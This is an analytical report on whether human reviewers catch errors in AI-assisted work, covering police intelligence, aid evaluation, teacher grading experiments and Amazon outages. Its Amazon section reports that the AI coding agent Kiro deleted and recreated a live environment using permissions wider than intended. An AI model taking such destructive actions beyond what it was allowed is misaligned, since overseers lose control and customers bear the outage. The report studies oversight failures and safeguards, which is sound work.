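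The argument is much stronger when applied to the report's conclusion. Even if a reviewer had corrected all eight inaccuracies, the report could still have given too little weight to the threats against the supporters, and searching for false sentences would not have revealed this. The reviewer would also have had to judge whether the disorder in Amsterdam justified excluding every Maccabi supporter from a match in Birmingham, and whether the police could have kept them apart from home fans and residents instead. Another consideration was how the exclusion would affect British Jews two weeks after a terrorist attack on a Manchester synagogue. These judgments require knowledge of policing and of the city, as well as access to intelligence that the report may have left out.

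As far as anyone has established, though, police officers did this weighing themselves, so the case is only indirect evidence about analyses written by AI. It does show how hard it is to check an analysis. Senior officers have always had to approve work that they could not easily have done themselves. Relins and Birks think this is easier with a colleague's work, because a colleague who reasons well is more likely to have reached a sound conclusion, but that seems to have been little help in Birmingham.

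The strongest reply to Relins and Birks is that checking work is often easier than producing it. It may take a day to find a source that settles a question, but only five minutes to open it and see whether it supports the claim. A reviewer can also send a report back because of one false premise, without knowing what the right report would conclude.

Suppose, for illustration, that an officer needs ten hours to write an assessment, six to gather the facts and four to weigh them. If an AI system drafts it instead, the reviewer spends one hour checking the facts and four weighing them again. The force saves half the time, and a person still judges the evidence. If weighing the facts took nine of the ten hours, the force would save almost no time.

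This calculation assumes that the AI system found all the facts that mattered. If it left some out, the reviewer has to search for them, which could use up most of the time saved. The reply therefore holds best for stated claims that the reviewer can check against an independent record, and is weakest for omissions and questions of emphasis, where Relins and Birks are largely right.

Even there, a reviewer does not always have to redo everything. In Birmingham, someone could have asked for all the intelligence on threats to the supporters, called a police force that had recently policed a Maccabi match, and talked to local Jewish leaders. These checks might have taken a day or two. They would have shown the group how much information was missing, though not whether the recommendation was right.

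Even a simple claim becomes hard to check if nobody keeps a record. The West Midlands officer on the 1 October video call took notes by hand, wrote them up in an email and then disposed of the notes. Nobody recorded the call, and the people Cooke's inspectors interviewed gave differing accounts of it. After 20 interviews, Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch police had said.

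## AI in the evaluation of aid projects

Evaluators of aid projects usually have too many records to work with, unlike Cooke's inspectors, who had too few. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) checks the self-evaluation of every project the bank completes. It also runs larger studies of what worked, for whom and in what circumstances, and a single study can involve more than 1,000 project documents.

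Aid evaluation is short of money. OECD's *AI for development evaluation* (2025) projected that official aid would fall by 9–17% in 2025, after a 9% fall in 2024, and argued that traditional evaluation cannot keep up with the demand for timely findings. CGIAR IAES, the evaluation service of an international agricultural research network, says evaluators have wider mandates, smaller budgets and tighter deadlines, and wants AI to take over their repetitive work. Without AI, evaluators may leave most of the documents unread.

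The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) began testing language models in spring 2023. After some early disappointments, a colleague asked whether IEG would accept an analyst who lied and hallucinated because they were "fast at Stata", a statistics program. Later experiments went better, and they form the basis of *Balancing Innovation and Rigor* (2025), a guidance note that IEG wrote with the evaluation office of the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency.

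### From finding documents to explaining results

An evaluation starts with finding the right projects, which is difficult when the topic is not clearly defined and projects are not labeled by it. *Identifying a Portfolio Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how the German Institute for Development Evaluation (DEval) piloted AI for this step in a study of support for the circular economy. In an early test, the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group had several GPT models decide from each project's stated objective whether it concerned disaster risk reduction, and compared the answers with earlier manual work. But objectives are short, and a road project that raises embankments against floods might mention only transport in its objective, so both the model and a human reviewer could miss it.

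The next step is screening, which evaluators measure by recall and precision. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the model keeps, and precision is the share of the kept documents that are relevant. According to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Balancing innovation and rigor*, an online article about the guidance note, a recall of 0.75 and a precision of 0.60 were sufficient for the first search in one literature review. At those scores, the model misses one relevant study in four, and two of every five studies it keeps are irrelevant. Low recall is worse than low precision, which mostly adds reading time. People can discard irrelevant studies as they read, but they won't read a missed study unless they go looking for it.

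To measure recall and precision, people label a set of documents by hand and compare their labels with the model's. IEG recommends using separate sets for adjusting the prompt and for the final test. Evaluators who reword a prompt until it handles 100 documents correctly have learned little about how it will handle the next 100. Simple accuracy would be misleading because relevant documents are rare. If one document in ten is relevant, a model that rejects every document is right 90% of the time.

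Evaluators then extract facts from the documents, such as how much of its target a project met. IEG found that completeness and relevance were still problems at this step. The Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI) reports that generic models, when comparing passages by meaning, treat "achieved 40% of the target" and "achieved 90% of the target" as nearly identical. SEI therefore trained two such models further on 8,852 pairs of texts, drawn from summaries of 1,281 documents that people had labelled. It acknowledges that this training treats each pair as simply alike or different, which suits ordered grades poorly. A reviewer can check an extracted percentage against its source passage, but omissions are again harder to catch.

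Classification went better, and the guidance note describes recall and precision as satisfactory. gLOCAL Evaluation Week's *AI in Action* outlines how IEG sorted more than 1,000 project documents by type of intervention. Staff developed categories from the material, had a language model assign them, compared the results with human validation and repeated the quality checks. But comparing labels does not show whether the categories are useful. If cash payments and food parcels share a category, evaluators will be unable to tell which worked better, even if every label is correct.

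Summaries and syntheses often have no human-written answer to compare them with, so IEG assessed their faithfulness (consistency with the source), relevance (selection of the most important content) and coherence (quality of the writing). The models scored high on all three, but the guidance note also lists completeness and relevance as remaining challenges in synthesis. Relevance presumably varied between tasks.

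A faithful text can still have the misleading omissions that Relins and Birks describe. For example, a synthesis might accurately describe nine successful projects but leave out a tenth that failed. A reviewer can find this gap by listing the main findings of the source reports and checking whether each one appears in the synthesis.

Newer tools attempt much larger syntheses, but their evaluation has not kept up. *ReadingMachine* (2026) describes a system that its developers ran on 152 documents about industrial policy, some of them more than 400 pages long. Staff at Oxfam America reviewed the output internally, but *ReadingMachine* describes the run as a demonstration and states that independent experts have not yet evaluated the system.

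The last step is to judge why a project worked. In an earlier experiment, IEG trained models to find the factors that project reports discuss and to label each as helping or hurting the project. The models identified most of these factors correctly. This recovers the report writer's explanation but does not test it. If the writer blamed late deliveries for a failure that had another cause, a model that reads the report correctly will still label late deliveries as a factor that hurt the project.

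Some evidence about AI judgement comes from a neighbouring field. *How Effectively Can Current LLMs Analyze Macrofinancial Issues?* (Ganum and Atashbar, 2026) compared GPT models with economists who had assessed the same material from the International Monetary Fund. The models' average accuracy on ratings was 71–75% for 2024. They tended to give higher ratings than the economists, with less spread, and performed poorly on open-ended questions that required contextual knowledge. Newer models may do better. If the same bias appeared in aid evaluation, though, failed projects would look merely mediocre, and these are often the ones an agency most needs to learn from. IEG wants models to score higher before anyone relies on them to judge whether projects met their targets.

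### Checking what the model excluded

A reviewer also has to check the documents the model excludes, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 of 1,000 documents are relevant, and the model keeps 150 and excludes 850.

| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Excluded | 10 | 840 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is 90% and precision is 60%. If a careful reviewer reads all 150 documents the model kept and removes the 60 irrelevant ones, precision rises to 100%, but the ten relevant documents the model missed are still missing. The reviewer cannot tell how many were missed, because the kept documents would look the same if the model had missed 200. Recall depends on the number of relevant documents in the whole collection, so the reviewer cannot calculate it from the kept documents alone.

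A reviewer can estimate how many relevant documents the model missed by reading a random sample of the documents it excluded. If the model excluded 850 documents and ten of them are relevant, a sample of 85 will contain one relevant document on average. A reviewer who finds exactly one would multiply by ten, since the sample is a tenth of the excluded documents, and correctly estimate that the model missed ten.

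The estimate could easily have been wrong. If the 850 documents include ten relevant ones, a sample of 85 will contain none of them about 35% of the time, one about 39% of the time, and two or more about 26% of the time. A reviewer who found none might conclude that the model had missed nothing. Even if the reviewer finds one, the 95% confidence interval for the number of missed documents runs from 1 to 52. Recall could therefore be between 63% and 99%, so the reviewer cannot tell from this sample whether the screening was excellent or poor.

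A larger sample gives a more precise estimate but uses up much of the time saved. If the reviewer read 425 excluded documents, nearly three times the number the model kept, and found five relevant ones, the interval would narrow to between 5 and 19 missed documents, or a recall of 83–95%. Labelling a random sample before the model runs would also take a lot of reading to give a precise estimate. Out of 200 labelled documents, about 20 would be relevant, and if the model kept 18 of those, the interval for recall would still run from roughly 68% to 99%.

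Which documents are missing also matters. Losing ten at random might hardly affect the conclusions, but if all ten came from French-speaking countries because the prompt used English terms, the evaluation could lose most of its evidence on a region. Finding even one missing document helps to identify such gaps, although it gives little indication of how many others are missing. If the document uses an unfamiliar name for the topic, the reviewer can search the rest of the collection for that name. Staff who know a country can also list the relevant projects they remember, and the reviewer can check whether the model kept them. This list is not a random sample, so it cannot be used to estimate recall, but checking it may reveal a serious gap in an afternoon.

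The team may still have been right to use the model. If it had time to read only 150 documents and picked them at random, it would find about 15 relevant ones, compared with 90 among those the model kept. A keyword search is the fairer comparison, since it would do better than chance.

### What project documents leave out

Even if a search found every relevant document, evaluators would have only what somebody wrote down. Much of the material used by the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) begins as self-evaluation, so its writers have an interest in how the project looks. In *Quality first*, IEG's director-general Sabine Bernabè and head of methods Estelle Raimondo warn that AI tools will give promotional claims the same weight as carefully cross-checked evidence unless evaluators invest in their sources.

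The final report of a hypothetical irrigation project might record that it built 40 kilometres of canals and set up a committee of farmers to share out the water. A model could extract both facts correctly. But the report might not mention that the committee's chair is a cousin of the district governor, because staff would hesitate to put that in an official document. It might also omit that farmers at the far end of the canal pay a guard to open the gate at night, because everyone there takes this for granted. And it would not show whether the women who do most of the planting wanted water on different days, because nobody asked them.

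If crops fail at the far end of the canal, the documents might suggest poor maintenance, and the agency might then pay for repairs that do not change who gets the water. Someone who knows the district would ask who holds the key to the gate, and the answer could change the explanation. Satellite images, which IEG also analyses with AI, could confirm independently of the project's staff that the fields are dry, but they could not show who had kept the gate shut.

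More fluent AI does not necessarily fill these gaps. CGIAR IAES cites a study that tested language models with questions from women farmers in India. Some answers reinforced stereotypes, missed structural inequalities, or gave advice that sounded helpful but ignored limits on what the women could do. The study is only indirect evidence because it tested farming advice rather than evaluation. Still, an evaluator who relied on similar answers would misunderstand why women had not adopted a new crop.

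Privacy creates another gap. Bernabè and Raimondo give interviews with vulnerable people as an example of sensitive material that evaluators may choose to keep away from AI. This protects the people interviewed, but an AI-written synthesis will then lack their views unless an evaluator adds them. The evaluator also has to check the synthesis against the interviews, because they may contradict its main conclusion. Checking the police's analysis in Birmingham involves the same difficulty.

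### Understanding enough to intervene

Local knowledge is of limited use to a reviewer who does not know what the software did with the documents. In the irrigation example, a ministry official might know every canal in the district but not know that the model had excluded 850 documents. Ferreyra and Hatcher-Mbu (2026) make this point in *Beyond the Algorithm*, written for Development Gateway, which has worked on digital systems for the public sector for 25 years. They want to keep a human in the loop, but warn that in some complex processes "the human may just not understand the process enough" to intervene meaningfully, and that automation bias can create an "illusion of accountability".

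Ferreyra and Hatcher-Mbu propose that public agencies start with specific uses, evaluate the technology against them, and settle licensing and how a system will use their data. In low- and middle-income countries, agencies should also identify obstacles later in service delivery, since a better analysis does little for farmers if nobody can act on it. Ferreyra and Hatcher-Mbu add that human review improves results only if reviewers have the time, context and authority to disagree with the system, and if the agency learns from their feedback.

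These conditions are sensible, but they do not specify how much an agency's reviewers must understand or how the agency can find out whether they do. An agency can partly address this by breaking the work into small steps, as IEG recommends, so that people can at least check the parts they understand. For example, an official who cannot assess a prompt can still read a sample of excluded documents and recognise a project that belongs in the study. *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework* (2026) takes a similar approach to testing. Experts evaluate four language models separately on screening, extraction, analysis and synthesis, so that a good score on one task cannot hide a poor score on another. The test documents are about AI and jobs, but the method would suit aid projects equally well.

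IEG has also changed who checks AI-assisted work. Bernabè and Raimondo acknowledge that managers know much less about an AI-assisted analysis than the analysts who carried it out, and write that "the hierarchy can't be omniscient". Their strategy gives a larger role to an AI Review Board and to a community of analysts, data scientists and evaluators who discuss failures as well as successes. New or high-risk uses have their own protocols. IEG says that it publishes the model, the validation methods and the accuracy figures behind its reports, so an outside reader who sees a recall of 0.75 can ask what was in the quarter of the relevant documents that the model missed. However, reviewers who understand the model may never have visited the places those documents describe, so someone who has should help to read the excluded documents.

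## An experiment on whether teachers correct AI grading errors

A reviewer who knows the subject and can see the right answer may still leave an AI system's error in place. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece. The teachers reviewed a student's work with a deliberately wrong grade. The researchers told some that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI system had. Teachers who thought the grade came from an AI corrected it less, but only when it was too low.

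### How the experiment worked

Each teacher saw one exercise from their own subject. A list marked each of the five parts of the student's answer as correct or incorrect, so teachers could work out the fair grade by counting. The suggested grade was always 5 out of 10, but the work deserved an 8 in the harsh version, where four parts were correct, and a 2 in the lenient version, where only one was. A computer randomly assigned the source of the grade and the direction of the error, and each teacher entered the grade they thought the work deserved.

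Goulas and colleagues measured the outcome with the "grading fairness gap", the distance between the teacher's grade and the fair one:

grading fairness gap = |teacher's grade − fair grade|

A teacher who kept the 5 had a gap of 3 in either version, and one who gave the fair grade had a gap of 0.

| Suggested grade | Mean gap, "colleague" | Mean gap, "AI" | Adjusted difference | 95% confidence interval |
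|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 | −0.63 to 0.41 |

The adjusted differences account for the teachers' subject, county, age, experience and other characteristics. Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label made the gap for harsh grades 22% larger, which is the adjusted difference of 0.30 divided by 1.38. The unadjusted means differ by only 0.20, or 14%. The confidence interval for the adjusted increase is roughly 8% to 36%, so the label probably made teachers correct less, but how much less is uncertain.

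Teachers also left many errors in place when they thought a colleague had made them. The gap is an average distance, so it doesn't show how many teachers caught the error. If every teacher had either kept the 5 or given the 8, the means would imply that 46% kept a colleague's harsh grade and 53% kept the AI's. The gaps were larger for lenient grades, whether attributed to a colleague or the AI. Some of those teachers may have counted correctly and decided that a 2 was too discouraging, rather than missed the error.

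### How certain the asymmetry is

The difference between the effects on harsh and lenient grades is less certain than the effect on harsh grades alone. The confidence interval for lenient grades is wide enough to include an increase as large as the one for harsh grades. If the two estimates are independent, they differ by about 0.41, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.96, which includes zero. Goulas and colleagues found a statistically significant difference when they analysed both versions in one model, so the asymmetry has some support, but it should be confirmed in another experiment.

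*Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024) is the experiment's public preregistration, a plan that researchers publish before collecting data. It describes 600 teachers in two groups and does not mention harsh and lenient errors. Part of the registration is not public and may contain the rest of the plan, so outsiders cannot confirm that the researchers had planned, before they saw the data, to compare harsh and lenient errors.

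To explain the asymmetry, Megalokonomou said in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." To test such explanations, the researchers had teachers rate the source of the grade on its ability, intentions, fairness, responsibility and understanding. Statistically, ratings of ability accounted for 73% of the label's effect on harsh grades, and ratings of responsibility for 47%. The shares total more than 100% because the ratings overlap.

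This part of the evidence is weak. Goulas and colleagues write that the AI label was associated with higher perceived ability in the harsh version, but also that teachers in both versions rated a human grader as more able than an AI. These findings seem hard to reconcile. Teachers also gave the ratings after grading, and someone who had just accepted a 5 might rate its source as competent to justify that decision. The researchers call the analysis suggestive.

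### Who deferred to the AI, and whether distrust helped

For harsh grades, the AI label widened the gap by 0.44 to 0.53 points among teachers under 51, those with a master's degree or doctorate, humanities teachers and those who rated their technological skills highly. The effect was small and not statistically significant among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers and those who rated their technological skills lower.

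Monash Business School described younger, more educated and more confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. The published estimates measure only how much the label changed each group's grading, so a group could react strongly to the label and still correct more errors overall than another group. Some of the confidence intervals also overlap, so Goulas and colleagues advise caution in comparing groups.

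Most of the teachers were wary of AI grading. On a scale from −5 to 5, they averaged −1.03 for willingness to let AI grade and −1.33 for its ethical acceptability. Yet nearly half used AI at least weekly to prepare lessons. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant; if anything, it went the other way."

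The averages do not support the second half of that claim, because teachers as a group could distrust AI and still defer to it even if those who distrusted it most deferred least. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) found this kind of pattern among 2,784 online workers who checked suggested carbon emission figures against tables in company reports. Workers who had expressed scepticism about AI a week earlier found errors more reliably and were more accurate overall. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or other demographic factors.

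Distrust therefore probably helps a reviewer, though general unease about AI was not enough to make the teachers watch for errors in a particular grade. Sceptics might also change more correct answers. If so, their advantage would be smaller with a more accurate system.

### What the experiment leaves open

The student work, the checklist and the wrong grade were identical under both labels, so apart from chance, only the label could have caused the difference in correction. Keeping them identical also meant that no AI system produced the grades teachers saw. The researchers built the errors with a panel that included three educators, and checked that ChatGPT-4o made similar mistakes when it graded the exercises. Even so, a wrong total next to a list of correct answers is unusually easy to catch, whereas an AI that misread the student's argument would also get the list wrong.

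Teachers graded a single exercise in a survey that typically took about seven minutes, and no real student received the grade. With real students, they might have been more careful, or tired after marking 30 other papers. Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity and time pressure could lead teachers to defer more to the AI or to judge more independently.

People may become worse at catching AI errors with repeated use, which a one-off experiment cannot capture. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own research, in which systems that gave direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors.

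The experiment also had no group of teachers who graded without an AI suggestion, so it cannot show whether teachers would have done better alone. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025), a registered follow-up, includes such a group. It also mixes correct and incorrect AI grades, which should show how often teachers change a correct grade to a wrong one, as well as how often they fix a wrong one.

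### Whether people and AI do better together

Testing whether a reviewer improves results requires comparing people and AI together with each of them alone. The meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 to make this comparison. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Compared with that stronger performer, the combination tended to do worse at making decisions and better at creating content. It also tended to beat both when people alone outperformed AI alone.

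Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with almost entirely new studies, covering 420 papers, and got a similar result. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61), but still 0.35 lower than whichever of the two did better alone (0.18 to 0.52 lower). In the earlier analysis, the differences were 0.64 higher and 0.23 lower.

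The newer estimate of the loss has several weaknesses. It uses only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. Results varied widely between experiments. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so it probably reflects earlier models more than those of 2025 and 2026.

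"The better of the two" is also a demanding standard, because an organisation often does not know in advance whether its staff or its AI will do better. Many of the experiments tested people working with AI rather than reviewing its finished output. Still, the result suggests that a reviewer who can override a more accurate system may lower its average accuracy, since wrongful changes can outnumber corrections. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work, for instance by handling different subtasks, but this comparison was exploratory and does not show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

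### Knowing things that the model does not

An experiment by Bowman and colleagues in 2022 had seemed more encouraging. People who discussed difficult questions with a language model did better than unaided people or the model alone, apparently because they had learned to question it well. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found that people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer questions of factual knowledge correctly.

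Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. That strategy is more accurate than either the person or the model alone, as long as each knows things the other does not, and it requires no skill at detecting errors. The evidence is indirect, since people may also have talked longer about the questions they found hardest. If the explanation is right, reviewers will contribute less on questions of general knowledge as models improve. They can still contribute unwritten local knowledge, such as who holds the key to an irrigation gate.

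Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which participants had little relevant knowledge. They gave 192 people four questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and participants could talk to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, before deciding. The model's answer was right for three of the four questions. Participants got 55% right before talking to it and 71% afterwards, but they would have got 75% right by accepting its answer every time.

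The results also give a rough catch rate. Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them (38%) answered it correctly. In 20 of these cases the model gave the right answer during the conversation, so there was no error left to catch. Participants drew out contradictions or useful information by questioning the model in only 40 of the 192 cases (21%). The overall score of 71% implies that they also gave wrong answers to about 18% of the questions the model had got right, and that these mistakes outnumbered the corrections.

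More time and access to the internet did not solve the problem. In a second experiment, 106 freelancers each checked GPT-4's answers to 48 similar questions, and 75% of those answers were right. The freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each question online and got 73–74% correct. Ten people who did the research without seeing the AI's answers scored about the same. After their research, the participants who had seen the AI's answers were more confident in them, even in the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, since a search that confirms one claim in a wrong answer can make the whole answer look right.

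### Remedies for individual reviewers

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, distinguishes two ways to make people rely less on wrong advice. One is to get them to consider the evidence themselves, and the other is to help them understand the AI system and how reliable it is.

**Explanations** belong to the second approach and have mixed support. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier research in which explanations made people accept more advice, both right and wrong, without improving the team's performance. But Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI helped people more in experiments where it explained its answers. These findings are compatible because, if an AI is usually right, explanations that make people accept more of its advice will raise their scores even if they catch no more errors. Spatola describes a Stanford analysis that found explanations useful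 only under certain conditions, especially when checking the explanation takes less effort than doing the task and people have a reason to check.

**Financial incentives** also have mixed support. Beck and colleagues found that accuracy bonuses had no consistent effect on workers checking emission figures. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, a possible £6 bonus made no significant difference, but this was a poor test. Participants earned it only if another AI improved by imitating how they had questioned the model, and nobody achieved this. In the second experiment, some freelancers could earn $15 for each correct answer and did no better overall, though their instructions had also changed.

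Incentives did help in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), which reports five experiments. People with access to AI advice almost never withheld an answer, although the advice was usually wrong. When they were paid for accuracy, they asked for advice less often, answered more accurately and withheld judgement somewhat more. The results may differ because these participants could choose not to consult the AI, whereas Beck's workers were shown its suggestion. Money may affect whether people seek advice more than how well they spot errors in it.

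There is little evidence that general warnings alone are an effective remedy. Recchia and colleagues told all their participants that the AI was right most of the time but not always, and the participants still deferred to it. Because everyone received the warning, the experiments cannot show whether it helped a little. Megalokonomou also thinks that telling people AI can be wrong is not enough, but she has not reported a test of this. A warning attached to a particular answer may work better. *Is That Clear?* cites a study in which people relied less on a language model when it expressed uncertainty in the first person. Relying less on AI improves results only if people mainly reject the wrong answers.

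**Recording one's own judgement first** is a sensible precaution, but these experiments do not show how well it works because neither had a comparison group that skipped this step. Recchia and colleagues had participants estimate the answer before they saw the AI's, and many still moved towards wrong answers. The experts in *EduPanel* also scored the videos without AI first, but they missed more than half of the planted errors, which changed the AI's original scores by at least two points. People might have done even worse without recording their own judgement first.

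Some evidence supports the broader idea of making people think before they accept advice. *Is That Clear?* cites experiments in which prompts to deliberate reduced overreliance, although people liked systems with these prompts less. Writing down an answer first also leaves a record, so a second reviewer can see where someone abandoned a correct judgement.

There is tentative evidence that **showing people the case for both answers** helps. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, half the participants read an AI-written argument for each possible answer before they began their conversation. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance, and these participants did not do significantly better overall. In the second experiment, half the freelancers received AI-written research questions, which did not help.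 Experts judged most of the questions unlikely to lead to the right answer, which may be why.

**Reducing the effort of correcting errors** has better experimental support. Beck and colleagues randomly assigned some workers to supply the right figure whenever they flagged a wrong one. These workers made fewer corrections and accepted more errors. An organisation could therefore let reviewers flag doubtful figures and have someone else find the right ones, so that reviewers don't get more work for checking carefully.

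Training remains untested in this setting. Goulas and colleagues recommend teaching reviewers how AI systems go wrong and when the reviewers' own judgement is likely to fail. In 2026 they registered *Does AI training increase teacher productivity?*, a trial of an AI training programme for teachers. It will also measure how teachers respond to AI grades of varying strictness.

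## The Amazon outages and the review of AI-assisted changes

A software company can limit the harm from an error that every reviewer misses by restricting who may alter a live system, releasing a change to a few customers first, and undoing it if something breaks. Amazon has acknowledged that such limits failed in two incidents, one in December 2025 and one in early 2026. The company and the *Financial Times* (FT) disagree about how much AI contributed to them.

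### The dispute over the March outages

In early March 2026 some users of Amazon's shopping website could not pay, see prices or open their accounts. According to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), more than 22,000 of them reported problems to an outage tracker, and Amazon blamed "a software code deployment".

The FT then obtained a briefing note for a meeting of Amazon's retail engineers on 10 March. The note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning each affected many systems or customers, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The FT also reported a new rule that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

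Amazon replied on 11 March that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. It also denied introducing any new approval requirement for engineers who use AI. Amazon said the FT had corrected some of its initial claims, but did not specify which.

Some of these claims are compatible. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that the note originally dated the start of the pattern to the third quarter of 2025, whereas Amazon was counting incidents from a single week. An "AI-assisted change" also doesn't have to contain AI-written code, because an engineer can write it by hand on an AI tool's advice. The FT saw two versions of the note and reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. The deletion might have corrected a mistake or hidden something embarrassing.

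The two sides contradict each other about the approval rule. Other reports describe a different measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical retail systems. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* attributes this measure to internal documents. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that engineers working on these systems would need two reviews and would have to document their changes. If those reports are right, Amazon tightened review based on how critical a system was, rather than whether AI had helped or how senior the engineer was.

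Several publications repeated the disputed version. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported the approval rule without Amazon's denial, and Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* later presented the rule as fact. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, includes an AI-generated summary that attributes the outages to inadequate review of AI-generated code, although Amazon had denied that any such code was involved.

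### Advice from an outdated wiki

In the one incident that Amazon links to AI, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon's systems then allowed the mistake to have "broader impact than it should have". Amazon calls this a user error and says the cause was "unrelated to AI".

That is hard to accept as it stands, because the AI tool's advice was one of the steps that led to the outage. Still, Amazon has a point, since an engineer who read the same wiki page might have made the same mistake. The tool may have made the mistake more likely by giving the advice without clues to its age, such as the date on the page or a colleague's warning beneath it. Outsiders cannot tell whether it did, because Amazon has not published the advice.

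A search would have exposed Deloitte's invented books, but comparing the AI tool's advice with the wiki might have made the advice seem correct, because the wiki was out of date. To catch the error, a reviewer would have had to compare the advice with how the system now worked, or ask the team that ran it.

In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, a sharp critique of Amazon's replies, Quinn (2026) argues that the company did not have enough safeguards to stop one person's mistake from spreading. Amazon had the same kind of problem before engineers used language models. Fortune (2021) reported that an automated program meant to make the network of its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), more reliable had set off outages across the internet, affecting services as different as video streaming and robot vacuum cleaners.

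### The December 2025 disruption

The earlier incident happened in December 2025 at AWS, which Amazon says had no part in the March outages. AWS Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their spending, stopped working in one region in mainland China. Four people told the FT that an AWS system was down for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes. According to GeekWire, they said Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", the set of computing resources it was working on. The Stack reports that a senior employee told the FT the engineers had let the agent work without intervention and that the result was "entirely foreseeable".

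Amazon blamed "misconfigured access controls" and said the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. It also said no customer had contacted it about the disruption. Amazon did not say in its reply whether Kiro deleted the environment.

The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* reports that Kiro normally needed two people's approval to make changes, but it had the permissions of the engineer operating it, which were wider than expected. If so, the two accounts are compatible, because the agent did the damage, as the FT's sources say, using access it should not have had, as Amazon says. An approval rule offers little protection if an agent has enough access to make changes without approval.

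The FT also reported a second AWS outage involving AI. Amazon called this claim "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the dispute over this event was about which division it had affected.

### Senior approval and technical limits

Approval by a senior engineer puts a human in the loop, and limits on permissions keep people over the loop. In a staged release, a company gives a change to a small share of customers and widens the release only if nothing goes wrong. Staged release and quick reversal let people work on the loop, though software can do some of the monitoring.

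| Safeguard | Failure it can stop | What people must understand | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior approval | An error that an expert can see before release | What the change does and how the affected systems work now | The expert shares the mistaken belief or has too little time |
| Limits on permissions | A harmful action that the job does not require | Which actions each job needs and which could do serious damage | Someone sets the limits wrongly, or a permitted action does harm |
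| Staged release | The spread of a fault to every customer | What normal operation looks like | The fault is slow or silent, or affects a part that all customers share |
| Quick reversal | A long outage | That something is wrong and which change probably caused it | The change destroyed data or had effects that nobody can undo |

A senior engineer would have caught the wiki's advice only by knowing that it was out of date. Experienced staff are more likely to know this, but an engineer who had learned the system from the same page might have approved the change. An engineer watching a staged release would have had enough reason to stop it when failed payments jumped, even without knowing anything about the wiki.

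An invented example shows how much a staged release can reduce the harm from a faulty change. A shop handles 100,000 payments an hour, and the change makes one in five fail. If the shop releases it to 1% of customers and stops it after 30 minutes, 100 payments fail. If the shop releases it to everyone, 10,000 payments fail in 30 minutes and 120,000 in six hours.

Human approval seems more useful in the December case. A proposal to delete a live environment stands out, so even a reviewer with limited knowledge of Cost Explorer could have questioned it. Narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion without relying on anyone's attention. Quick reversal would probably have helped less, because rebuilding a deleted environment can take much longer than switching back to an earlier version of a program.

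Technical limits reduce how many people must understand a change when it is released, but someone still has to understand the system well enough to set them. The misconfigured access in December is an example of a limit set wrongly. Limits also cannot be used to judge whether a change is a good idea. Software that consistently charges customers the wrong delivery fee might pass through a staged release without setting off an alarm.

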